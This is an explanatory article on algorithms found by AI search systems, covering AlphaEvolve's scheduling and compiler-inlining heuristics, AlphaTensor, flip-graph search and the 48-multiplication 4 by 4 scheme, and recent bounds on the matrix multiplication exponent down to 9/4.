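# Algorithms and optimizations discovered by AI in computing and machine learning

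## What it means for a machine to discover an algorithm

Google's data centres use a rule a few lines long to rank the machines that could take each new job. It compares the processor capacity and memory the job needs with what each machine has free. A search program called AlphaEvolve, not an engineer, came up with the rule. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it had been in production for over a year by May 2025.

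Automated algorithm discovery is the use of computers to search for procedures that do a computing task better than the ones people have written. The practice is older than modern AI. In the 1980s, researchers had computers enumerate machine-code programs to find the shortest one that computed a given function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) traces a line from that work through genetic search and random sampling to the AlphaEvolve system, which uses language models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google was using the system as a regular tool in chip design. "Discovery" can mean many different things here, and a small example helps distinguish them.

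### A toy search

*Algorithm*, a dictionary entry hosted by the US standards institute NIST (Black, 2020), defines an algorithm as "a computable set of steps to achieve a desired result". Suppose the desired result is the fifteenth power of a number a, computed using only multiplication. Repeatedly multiplying by a takes fourteen multiplications. A well-known shortcut, the binary method, starts with a and goes through the binary digits of the exponent after the first, squaring the result at each digit and then multiplying by a if the digit is 1. For 15, which is 1111 in binary, it produces a², a³, a⁶, a⁷, a¹⁴ and a¹⁵, using six multiplications. A search could check whether five would be enough.

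Each sequence of multiplications the computer tries is a candidate, and the search space is the set of all candidates it can propose. Suppose each step multiplies two powers already available or squares one of them. There is one possible first step, then three possible second steps, then six, ten and fifteen, so the search space contains 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 × 15 = 2,700 candidates with five multiplications. The evaluator is the automatic procedure that checks and scores each candidate. Here it adds the exponents, rejects any sequence that does not end at a¹⁵, and counts the steps in the rest. The baseline is the existing method used to measure any gain, here the binary method, which takes six multiplications.

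Among the 2,700 the computer will come across a², a³, a⁶, a¹², a¹⁵, whose last step multiplies a¹² by the a³ left over from earlier. It can then run through all 180 candidates with four multiplications, find that none works, and so prove that five is the minimum. (Three multiplications get no further than a⁸.)

The binary method always gives the right power, but it is only a heuristic for finding short sequences. A heuristic is a rule that usually gives good decisions but doesn't guarantee the best one. Black counts heuristics as one kind of algorithm, and much of the software discussed as "algorithm discovery" consists of heuristics.

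If the aim is speed, the number of multiplications is a proxy: an easy measurement used in place of the quantity that is really wanted. A chip that can do two multiplications at once cannot speed up the five-step sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. A sequence with six multiplications can finish sooner on that chip because it takes four rounds instead of five: a² first, then a³ and a⁴ together, then a⁷ and a⁸ together, then a¹⁵. Someone who had to raise billions of numbers to the fifteenth power would probably use a GPU, a chip that carries out many calculations in parallel. A small program that runs one heavy operation like this on a GPU is called a kernel, and the sensible way to evaluate a kernel is to measure its running time.

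### Searching a space too large to list

Listing every candidate soon becomes impractical. With ten multiplications, the toy space contains more than 141 billion sequences, and the programs that engineers care about have far more than ten steps. Most searches of the past decade therefore use one or more of three techniques to decide what to try next.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. The system is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training gradually changes to improve the outputs. The toy search becomes a one-player game in which the position is the list of powers computed so far, a move multiplies two of them, and reaching a¹⁵ in fewer moves gives a higher score. At first the network's moves are close to random. After each batch of games, the training procedure changes the weights so that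 moves from high-scoring games become more likely. The hard part is identifying the good moves, because nobody labels them and a reward at the end of a long game carries little information about which moves led to it. AlphaTensor, the DeepMind system that found new ways to multiply small matrices in 2022, learned from a game of this kind.

Evolutionary search does not need a neural network. The computer keeps a pool of candidates, makes changed copies of some of the better ones, scores the copies, and repeats this for many rounds. In the toy case, a change might replace one factor in one step. Most such changes ruin the sequence, but a few shorten it, and the computer copies and changes the shortened sequences in the next round. The pool also needs some variety, since a pool of near-copies can get stuck at a sequence that no single change improves. For decades, programmers had to specify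 by hand the kinds of change the computer could make. Novikov and colleagues point out that such hand-written changes are hard to design and can fail to capture important features of a problem.

Large language models offer a way round this. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text, including a great deal of code, to predict the next fragment. It writes whole programs by predicting repeatedly, and because each prediction depends on the text so far, a user can describe a task in ordinary words and get code back. The code may well be wrong, but this does limited harm inside an evolutionary search, because the evaluator runs every proposal and rejects the failures. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve as a loop in which a language model "mutates" some of the better programs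 and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the results.

According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, the user also writes a problem statement and a starting program, typically a naive one. The experts in the study spent many months on these, because they discovered some constraints only when the search violated them. When a machine discovers an algorithm, it finds a candidate in a space that people chose, using a score that people also chose.

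### A program, a trained model or a setting

People call it discovery when a search returns a program they can read, a trained network that replaces a program, or a better number to use in an existing method. Researchers have applied all three approaches to the same decision inside a compiler.

A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, may "inline" a function call by replacing it with the body of the called function. Inlining removes the overhead of the call and sometimes reveals code that the compiler can delete, but copying the same body into many places can make the program larger. No known method finds the best set of calls to inline for a large program in reasonable time, so compilers use heuristics. The hand-written inlining heuristic in LLVM, a widely used compiler, is 2,115 lines long.

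Google had earlier trained a neural network to make the same decision when the aim is a small program. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *Magellan*, a talk to LLVM developers, list Chrome on mobile phones and the Android search app among the software built with the network. The talk also introduced a replacement, Magellan, which connects AlphaEvolve to the compiler and searches for a rule written as ordinary C++ code. The best rule it found for size has 143 lines. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, tested this rule on more than ten production programs. Compared with LLVM's own rule, it cut their size by 8.79% on average, and the network cut it by 8.52%. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the baseline, since the new rule beat the network by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The network was about two years old and had not been retrained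 for the comparison.

The two products do nearly the same job, but the 143-line rule is easier to understand. Anyone who knows C++ can see that it favours functions with a single caller, since inlining such a function removes both the call and the separate function body. The network's weights can't be read this way, and the compiler needs built-in support for neural networks to run it. Google's engineers gave similar reasons for preferring readable code to deep reinforcement learning for the scheduling rule. The discovered rule's brevity is weaker evidence in its favour than it looks, though, because LLVM's long rule serves speed as well as size. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a discovered rule with the same scope would stay short.

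In Magellan, a good part of the efficiency came from finding a rule's settings separately from its logic, though the settings alone would not count as a new algorithm. The language model can leave blanks in the rule for thresholds and weights, and a separate tuning program fills them in. When the language model had to pick both the logic and the numbers, over 65% of its candidates failed outright. With the tuner, the share fell to 13%, because once a rule compiles, the tuner can try many numbers without rebuilding the compiler. On a test program, the search with the tuner passed a 5% reduction in about five hours, while the search without it took a day and a half to reach 5.23%.

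### The case of the tile size

Programs and settings are harder to tell apart than these examples suggest. To multiply two large matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), a kernel cuts them into blocks, or tiles, small enough for the chip's fast memory. The tile size can greatly affect the running time but doesn't change the result. Engineers have traditionally either run a tuner for each new matrix shape or written a heuristic that computes a tile size from the shape.

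A tile size tuned for one matrix shape is a setting, but AlphaEvolve searched for a heuristic that chooses the tile size for any shape. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real users of a kernel that helps to train Google's Gemini models, used half of them in the search, and kept the other half to test the result. This split suggests a workable criterion, which is to count a search result as an algorithm if it also gives good answers for inputs that played no part in the search. By this standard the heuristic is a discovered algorithm, even though it outputs only settings.

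The criterion does not settle every case, and the toy search is an example. A known variant of the binary method handles the exponent's digits in blocks, and the width of the block is a setting. At width one, it gives the familiar six multiplications. At width two, it computes a² and a³, squares a³ twice to reach a¹², and multiplies by a³, which is the five-step sequence that the exhaustive search found. Whether the search seems to have found a new procedure or a better setting therefore depends on whether the observer already knew the variant.

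Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, measured how often this matters. They recorded 121 runs of four search systems that use language models, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Changing numbers was the most common of the nine types of edit they distinguished. They then took 36 programs from the middle of various runs, kept the structure of each fixed, and gave an ordinary tuner 24 tries at the settings. Tuning improved 22 of the 36. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score from the whole run, and 13 equalled or beat it. On one geometry problem, the full search had reached 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886.

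On such mathematical tasks, then, much of what a search does late in a run is expensive tuning. But the frozen structures came from earlier in the runs, so the searches do more than tune. Edits that altered a program's architecture were rarer than edits that changed its numbers, but they were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues propose reporting the headline score together with the best score that tuning alone can reach, so that readers can see how much of a gain comes from structure. Few of the well-known results include that figure.

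### From a faster part to a faster whole

The tiling rule made its kernel 23% faster on average, and the training of Gemini took 1% less time. Both figures come from Novikov and colleagues and they do not conflict. The link between them is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original running time spent in the improved part, and s is the speed-up of that part. If the whole job originally took one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − f and the improved part now takes f/s. The overall speed-up is the old total time divided by the new.

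Suppose a program spends 30% of its time raising numbers to the fifteenth power, and that this time is proportional to the number of multiplications. Reducing the multiplications per power from six to five makes that part 6/5 = 1.2 times as fast. The whole program then runs 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/1.2) = 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as fast. Even if computing the powers took no time, the program would run only 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast. Applied to the Gemini figures, the same formula implies that the kernel took up roughly a twentieth of training time.

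### How exact the evaluator is

Some scores are more trustworthy than others. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for customers who want to use AlphaEvolve, lists four ways to produce one: apply a formula to the candidate's output, time the candidate on real hardware, run a simulation or replay recorded conditions, or train a model and score it on data held back from training. Many users combine two of them, using a quick score to guide the search and a slower one to confirm the winners. The guide rules out problems whose results only a person can judge.

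The cases that follow are ordered roughly from the most exact evaluator to the least. Algebraic identities, which either hold or fail, come first. Timings and simulations come next, followed by small training runs, whose results may not carry over to large ones.

Experiments with Magellan suggest that search is harder when the score is inexact. The size of a compiled program is the same every time it is measured, and a search for smaller programs that began from a rule of never inlining anything overtook LLVM's heuristic well within a day and a half. Chen and colleagues then searched for faster programs. Small benchmarks are often poor proxies for large programs, so they timed a whole compiler as it ran, a measurement that is slow and noisy. From the same starting rule, the search levelled off after 60 rounds with code about 2.4% slower than LLVM's. A stronger language model, given 100 rounds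 and about a week, did not beat LLVM either. It beat LLVM only when the researchers restarted it from the best rule that the weaker model had found.

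## Multiplying small matrices with fewer multiplications

A recipe for multiplying two matrices is an algebraic identity, so a computer can check it exactly by expanding every bracket. The textbook recipe for two 2 by 2 matrices A and B needs eight multiplications, because each of the four entries of the product C is a sum of two products, such as c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. (The first subscript gives the row and the second the column.) In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to manage with seven:

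- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Sums and differences of these products give the entries of C:

- c₁₁ = p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − p₂
- c₁₂ = p₁ + p₂
- c₂₁ = p₃ + p₆
- c₂₂ = p₁ + p₅ + p₇ − p₃

For example, p₁ + p₂ expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the correct top-right entry of the product. The scheme needs 18 additions and subtractions where the textbook method needs four, so it isn't worth using when the matrix entries are single numbers.

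### Why the scheme works on blocks

Replacing a multiplication with extra additions saves more work when the entries are themselves matrices. A large matrix can be split into four square blocks, with each block treated as an entry. Adding two m × m blocks takes m² additions, while multiplying them the textbook way takes m³ multiplications, so for large m, avoiding one block multiplication saves more work than many extra block additions create.

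Strassen's formulas work on blocks as well as numbers because they never rely on xy being equal to yx, which is true for numbers but generally not for matrices. Each of the seven products has entries of A on the left and entries of B on the right, and the terms cancel without swapping that order. The same formulas can therefore compute each of the seven block products, then the smaller products inside those, down to single numbers. Each time the matrix size doubles, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of seven instead of eight, so multiplying two n by n matrices takes about n^2.807 multiplications instead of n³. The lowest exponent that any method can reach, called ω, concerns very large matrices. For 4 by 4 matrices, two levels of Strassen's method take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, while the textbook method takes 64.

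### Schemes as sums of simple tables

Searching for such schemes requires a uniform way to write them down. One can start with a three-dimensional table, or tensor, that has one cell for every combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A cell holds 1 if the product of its A and B entries is a term in its C entry, and 0 otherwise. For 2 by 2 matrices, the table measures 4 by 4 by 4 and contains eight ones.

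Three lists of coefficients describe each multiplication in a scheme. The list u gives the combination of A's entries, v gives the combination of B's entries, and w gives the entries of C that receive the result. Together they define a rank-one term, a table of the same size in which cell (i, j, k) holds uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ. The table for Strassen's p₁, which goes into c₁₂ and c₂₂, has four nonzero cells. Only one of them, a₁₁b₁₂ in c₁₂, belongs in the product AB, and Strassen's other multiplications cancel the remaining three.

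A scheme is correct exactly when its rank-one terms add up to the target table, and it uses one multiplication per term. The smallest possible number of terms is called the tensor rank. Checking a scheme for 4 by 4 matrices means comparing 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, which is trivial for a computer. Finding a short list of terms is much harder. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The rank is seven for 2 by 2 matrices, but it is unknown even for 3 by 3.

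### AlphaTensor's game

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the problem into a single-player game. The game starts with a table containing the target tensor. On each move, the player chooses u, v and w, with coefficients from a small set such as the integers from −2 to 2, and the program subtracts the resulting rank-one term from the table. The player wins when every entry in the table is zero. The chosen terms then add up to the target, so every win gives a correct algorithm that uses one multiplication per move.

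The player loses one point per move, which rewards short games. If it runs out of moves before the table is empty, it also loses points equal to an upper estimate of the number of terms still missing, so the score of a failed game gives some indication of how close it came.

For 4 by 4 matrices, u, v and w have 16 coefficients each, and five possible values per coefficient give 5⁴⁸ moves (more than 10³³), too many for AlphaTensor to list. Instead, its neural network takes the current table as input and produces a sample of promising moves and an estimate of the score still to come. A tree search, adapted from DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, tries out continuations of those moves and picks one. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search preferred and the scores actually obtained in the games.

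Learning from these games alone would be slow, so Fawzi and colleagues also made five million training examples by working backwards, which is easy. They drew random lists of terms, added each list up, and trained the network to recover the list from the sum. The sums do not resemble the matrix multiplication tensor much, yet training on both kinds of data worked substantially better than training on either alone. The researchers also expressed the target tensor in about 100,000 random coordinate systems. Its rank is the same in all of them, and a solution in any one converts back into an ordinary scheme. Training took about a week on 64 cores of Google's TPU chips, with 1,600 further processes playing the games.

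AlphaTensor used one network for every format up to 5 by 5. It rediscovered Strassen's scheme and matched or beat the best known count for every format. For a 4 by 5 matrix times a 5 by 5 matrix, it needed 76 multiplications, against a previous best of 80. Its most famous result was a 4 by 4 scheme with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 for that size. This scheme works only modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Cancellation is easier there because any unwanted product that appears twice vanishes. AlphaTensor did not improve on 49 for ordinary numbers, which neural networks and physical simulations use, but it found more than 14,000 essentially different schemes with 49 multiplications.

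In a skew-symmetric matrix, each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. AlphaTensor found schemes for multiplying such a matrix by a vector at sizes three to six. The researchers spotted the pattern in these schemes, extended it to every size n and proved it correct. The general method needs about n²/2 multiplications, half as many as earlier methods.

### What the timings measured

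In a separate experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added measured running time to AlphaTensor's reward. AlphaTensor searched for the fastest way to multiply matrices split into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks, each with 2,048 rows, on an Nvidia V100 GPU and on a second-generation TPU. Each chip's standard routine multiplied the individual blocks. In *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) reported algorithms "10-20% faster than the commonly used algorithms on the same hardware".

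The baseline in that comparison is ordinary matrix multiplication, and Strassen's algorithm alone achieves much of the gain. On the GPU, at the size used in the search, two levels of Strassen beat the standard routine by 4.3% and AlphaTensor's algorithm beat it by 8.5%. On the TPU the figures were 6.6% and 10.3%. The discovered algorithms have the same theoretical complexity as two levels of Strassen and use more additions, but the compiler could merge those additions more efficiently. An algorithm tuned for one chip gained only 2.8% or 4.4% on the other. The multiplication count was a poor proxy for speed on the GPU, where two levels of Strassen cut the number of block products by 23%, from 64 to 49, but ran only 4.3% faster than the standard routine.

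### Random walks do nearly as well

AlphaTensor's paper, published in *Nature* on 5 October 2022, reduced the lowest known number of multiplications for 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Within days, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) reduced it to 95. The paper also presented a new scheme for 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications.

Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, then explained the method, which involves no learning. Suppose a scheme contains two products with the same left factor: x·y, which it adds to some entries w of C, and x·y′, which it adds to entries w′. A "flip" rewrites the pair:

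x ⊗ y ⊗ w + x ⊗ y′ ⊗ w′ = x ⊗ (y + y′) ⊗ w + x ⊗ y′ ⊗ (w′ − w)

The first product on the right now adds an unwanted x·y′ to w, and the second subtracts it. The scheme is still correct and has the same number of products, but its factors are different. After enough flips, the scheme may contain x·y, x·y′ and x·(y + y′). The last is the sum of the other two, so the scheme doesn't need it. Kauers and Moosbauer call removing it a reduction.

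The flip graph has one point for each scheme, treating schemes that differ only by a symmetry as the same, and flips and reductions connect the points. The search follows a random path through the graph and takes a reduction whenever one is available. A C program can take 100 million steps in minutes and needs almost no memory. Kauers and Moosbauer worked modulo 2 because there are fewer possible factors, which makes shared factors more common.

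Strassen's scheme is eight steps from the textbook method. For 3 by 3 matrices, more than 95% of walks of ten million steps reduced the count from 27 multiplications to 23, a record from 1976. None reached 22, though the best proven lower bound was only 19. For larger formats, the researchers kept a pool of schemes at each multiplication count and started new walks from them. Starting only from the textbook method, this approach matched or beat AlphaTensor in every format except 5 by 5 times 5 by 5. For a 4 by 4 matrix times a 4 by 5 matrix, it found a scheme with 60 multiplications modulo 2, compared with AlphaTensor's 63.

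The exception, 5 by 5 matrices, is the best evidence that AlphaTensor's neural network contributed something the walks could not easily find. Walks from the textbook method stopped at 97 multiplications, while walks from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme reached 95 within seconds.

Kauers and Moosbauer also tested whether their schemes could be extended beyond arithmetic modulo 2. They tried to refine each one into a scheme modulo 4, then modulo 8 and so on, until they could recover a scheme with ordinary fractions. None of their more than 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications could be refined even to modulo 4. Some of their other schemes could be fully converted, and these set records for ordinary numbers, including 97 multiplications for 5 by 5 matrices.

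The method has stayed in use longer than the system that prompted it. According to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026), Moosbauer and Poole lowered the 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 records further by walking only among symmetric schemes. This restriction shrinks the graph but excludes every asymmetric scheme.

### Forty-eight

For 4 by 4 matrices of ordinary numbers, the count was still 49. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve had produced a scheme with 48 multiplications over the complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's candidates were programs that search for decompositions, rather than the decompositions themselves. It started from a fairly standard numerical routine, which begins with random coefficients, adjusts them gradually until the terms nearly add up to the target, and rounds the result to get an exact scheme. AlphaEvolve rewrote this routine,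 and the evaluator scored each version by the smallest number of terms it reached.

AlphaEvolve was probably not the first to reach 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that Igor Kaporin had already announced a similar result in a November 2024 paper on solving the same equations by least squares.

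Critics also objected that 46 multiplications were already enough. Abraham Waksman had shown this in 1970, and Andreas Rosowski had found another such method in 2019. Both assume that the entries commute, and an older identity from Shmuel Winograd shows what that assumption buys:

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁

The product (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) expands to a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁. If b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, the two middle terms give the sum that matrix multiplication needs, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, with one product instead of two. The term a₁a₂ depends only on a row of A and b₂b₁ only on a column of B, so each can be calculated once and reused for a whole row or column of C. For 4 by 4 matrices, this takes 32 products for the entries, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, a total of 48.

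When the entries are blocks instead of numbers, b₂a₂ generally differs from a₂b₂, so the identity fails. Schemes of this kind can help at the last level of a recursion, where the entries are numbers, but not at the levels above it. The objection is therefore right about isolated 4 by 4 matrices but not about recursive multiplication, which is the reason for wanting a lower tensor rank. Research on the commuting case continues separately, for example in *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025).

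A second, stronger objection was that AlphaEvolve's scheme uses complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three or four real multiplications, so for matrices of real numbers, a scheme with 48 complex products needs far more real multiplications than Strassen's 49. In June 2025, Dumas and colleagues solved this problem by finding a change of coordinates that makes all of the scheme's coefficients rational. Such changes use the fact that AB equals (AV)(V⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix V, and they turn one correct scheme into another with the same number of multiplications. The resulting scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2. The same approach worked for AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying a 3 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 7 matrix, which had lowered the count from 66 to 63. In February 2026, Moran, Schwartz and Yuan showed that it cannot work for Kaporin's scheme.

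### How much one multiplication saves

When multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, a 4 by 4 scheme can recurse six times before it reaches single numbers, because 4,096 = 4⁶. A scheme with 49 products per level uses 49⁶, or about 13.8 billion, multiplications. A scheme with 48 uses 48⁶, or about 12.2 billion, which is 11.6% fewer. The textbook method uses 68.7 billion.

This leaves out the additions. If a scheme with 48 products also needs s additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants, the total number of operations T(n) satisfies T(n) = 48·T(n/4) + s·(n/4)². For large n the solution is close to

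(1 + s/32) · n^2.7925

The first rational version had s = 315, which gives a leading constant of about 10.84. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) cut s to 204 and the constant to 7.375. Winograd's version of Strassen's algorithm, which uses fewer additions than the original, has a constant of 6 but a slightly larger exponent, 2.8074. At n = 4,096, the improved scheme with 48 products takes about 90 billion total operations, and the Strassen–Winograd scheme takes about 83 billion. The improved scheme needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than roughly a million rows. With the constant of 10.84, that threshold would have been above 10¹⁷ rows.

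The two come much closer if a program converts the input matrices once into coordinates that make the sums simpler, does the whole recursion there, and converts the answer back. Dumas and colleagues reached a constant of 5.667 this way, compared with 5 for the corresponding version of Strassen–Winograd. Ignoring the conversions, their version takes 69.3 billion operations for matrices with 4,096 rows, and Strassen–Winograd takes 69.2 billion.

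Practical software rarely recurses down to single numbers, and stopping early changes how the schemes compare. Suppose a program applies a 4 by 4 scheme once and multiplies the blocks the textbook way. The scheme with 48 products saves one block product over schemes with 49, but it needs 204 other block operations, while the best known 49-product scheme needs 156. The 48-product scheme therefore uses fewer operations in total once the blocks have 25 rows or more. Whether it also saves time depends on how quickly a chip can move the blocks through memory, and AlphaTensor's GPU timings are a reason for caution.

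Computers round most non-integer results, and these rounding errors can grow faster in fast schemes than in the textbook method because fast schemes add and subtract large intermediate values. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) searches equivalent versions of the 48-product scheme for one that keeps these errors small. The new version's bound on the largest error grows as n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for the first rational version and n^2.577 for the best 2 by 2 scheme. These bounds measure the size of the inputs by the square root of the sum of their squared entries. If size is measured by the largest entry instead, Strassen's original scheme narrowly has the best bound, with an exponent of 3.585 against 3.605. In tests on random matrices with normally distributed entries, the new version was almost always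 the most accurate of the fast schemes. Besides its 48 products, it needs 284 operations per level, 80 more than the 48-product version that needs the fewest.

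## Matrix and integer multiplication for very large inputs

Theorists study how fast the number of operations must grow as n, the number of rows, increases without limit, far beyond the million or so rows at which the 48-product scheme becomes worthwhile. They measure this growth with the exponent ω, the smallest number such that, for every p greater than ω, some method multiplies two n by n matrices in a number of operations that grows no faster than nᵖ. The textbook method uses on the order of n³ operations, so ω is at most 3. It is at least 2 because any method must write down all n² entries of the product.

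The exponent describes how the number of operations grows with n, not the running time, because it leaves out the constant factor, which includes the work of a scheme's additions. Suppose a method takes 10¹² × n^2.25 operations. It beats a method that takes n³ only when n^0.75 exceeds 10¹², which means n must exceed 10¹⁶, and a matrix of that size has 10³² entries. The methods behind the record exponents of the past forty years are all "galactic", meaning that they are faster only for inputs too large ever to occur.

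### The last decimals of the laser method

*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the record bounds on ω over time. The bound fell from 2.807 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but only by another 0.004 in the next 35 years.

All the records in that period came from refinements of the "laser method". The method starts with many copies of a tensor that is easy to compute and sets variables to zero until a collection of separate matrix products remains. The more that remains, the better the bound. Deciding what to keep is a large numerical optimization over probability distributions. Any choice that satisfies the constraints proves a bound on ω, even if it is far from the best choice, so an optimizer can use any shortcut as long as the final numbers are checked exactly.

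In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the upper bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They first reformulated the problem to allow one more level of recursion, which raised the number of parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that improves the result, then lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve modified the researchers' optimization algorithm and brought the total reduction to about 0.000162, so its changes account for roughly 40% of the improvement. Even for matrices with a million rows, the lower exponent saves only about 0.2% of the operations, ignoring constant factors.

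Zadeh pushed the same method to 2.37115924 on 6 October. By then an entirely different approach had overtaken it.

### From 2.371 to 9/4

On 24 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an internal model that ω is below 2.258 for matrices of complex numbers. On 2 October it released another that lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25. Together, the two proofs lowered the bound about thirty times as much as it had fallen in the previous 35 years.

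Both proofs start from the multiplication of polynomials. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the mathematics that OpenAI released that October, the argument for 9/4 takes 13 pages and offers "no competitive finite matrix size". It doesn't produce a multiplication method. It relies on Strassen's 1980s theory of spectral points, which are rules that assign a number to every tensor. Combining two tensors multiplies their numbers, and reducing one tensor to another never raises the number. Strassen proved that the largest number any spectral point gives a tensor determines how many multiplications are needed to compute many combined copies of it. An inequality that holds for every spectral point therefore bounds ω without anyone having to write down an algorithm.

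Mathematicians extended and simplified the proof within weeks. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, proved the bound over every field (a number system that allows division by anything except zero). They also showed that the proof's current ingredients cannot give a bound below 9/4. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, found a version of the proof that avoids spectral points. On 27 October, Shpilka (2026) gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Three days later, Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave a self-contained construction that uses only whole-number arithmetic.

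### How polynomial packing works

A packing obtains many polynomial products from fewer multiplications, with only additions and other linear steps before and after. Take a polynomial A with a coefficients and c + 1 other polynomials P₁, P₂, and so on, with b coefficients each. The task is to multiply A by every one of them. Pass first encodes them as c polynomials, each one coefficient longer:

Eⱼ = Pⱼ − z·Pⱼ₊₁, for j from 1 to c

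The algorithm multiplies each Eⱼ by A, shifts the results by increasing powers of z and adds them. Every product in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

AE₁ + z·AE₂ + … + z^(c−1)·AE_c = AP₁ − z^c·AP_(c+1)

The product AP₁ fills the first a + b − 1 positions of this sum, and the last term starts at position c. If c is large enough, the two don't overlap, and the algorithm can read off AP₁. Subtracting AE₁ from AP₁ leaves z·AP₂, and the algorithm then recovers the remaining products one by one.

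This alone saves nothing, because the extra coefficients in the encoded polynomials cancel the benefit of one fewer multiplication. The saving comes from filling a gap in the sum. When c is at least a + 2b − 1, at least b positions between the two surviving terms hold only zeros. Pass takes a further polynomial Q, multiplies it by a symbol ε, and adds one of its coefficients to the last position of each Eⱼ. This doesn't lengthen the encoded polynomials, but it adds ε·z^b·AQ to the sum, and b coefficients of that product fall in the gap. Dividing by ε recovers them, and setting ε to zero removes the interference everywhere else. A standard technique then eliminates ε by running the calculation with several numerical values in its place and interpolating.

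With ten coefficients per polynomial and c = 30, thirty multiplications now produce 31 complete products and the middle part of another. The number of outputs grows by a factor of 1 + 2/c, while the length of the encoded polynomials grows by a factor of 1 + 3/c.

Pass applies the packing in many variables at once, so that the gains multiply, and exchanges the roles of the two inputs and the output, so that all three dimensions of the matrix product benefit. With 6d variables, each round increases the remaining work by a factor of about (1 + 3/c)^6d and the number of rows by about (1 + 2/c)^4d. The exponent is the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors. For large c it approaches

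(6d × 3/c) / (4d × 2/c) = 18/8 = 9/4

The result is an identity like Strassen's, with a fixed number of block products, that can be applied recursively in the ordinary way. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants are "enormous". Each round also multiplies the work by a fixed factor of 64, which only a large d can offset. By the inequalities in the proof, the identity beats even Strassen's exponent only for matrices with more than 10¹⁰⁰ rows, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

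Pass used OpenAI's Codex extensively to study the original proof and explore candidate constructions, though the main ideas were Pass's own. Another AI system, Aristotle, then formalized the result in a single run, producing about 3,600 lines of Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI's formal proof of its own bound is about 20,700 lines long, including a good deal of general-purpose material.

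### Why no method can beat 9/4

Pass pointed out that sufficiently good packings would bring the exponent arbitrarily close to 2, the value that many researchers expected. No one had ruled this out. The best lower bounds were constant multiples of n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², and a constant factor does not affect the exponent.

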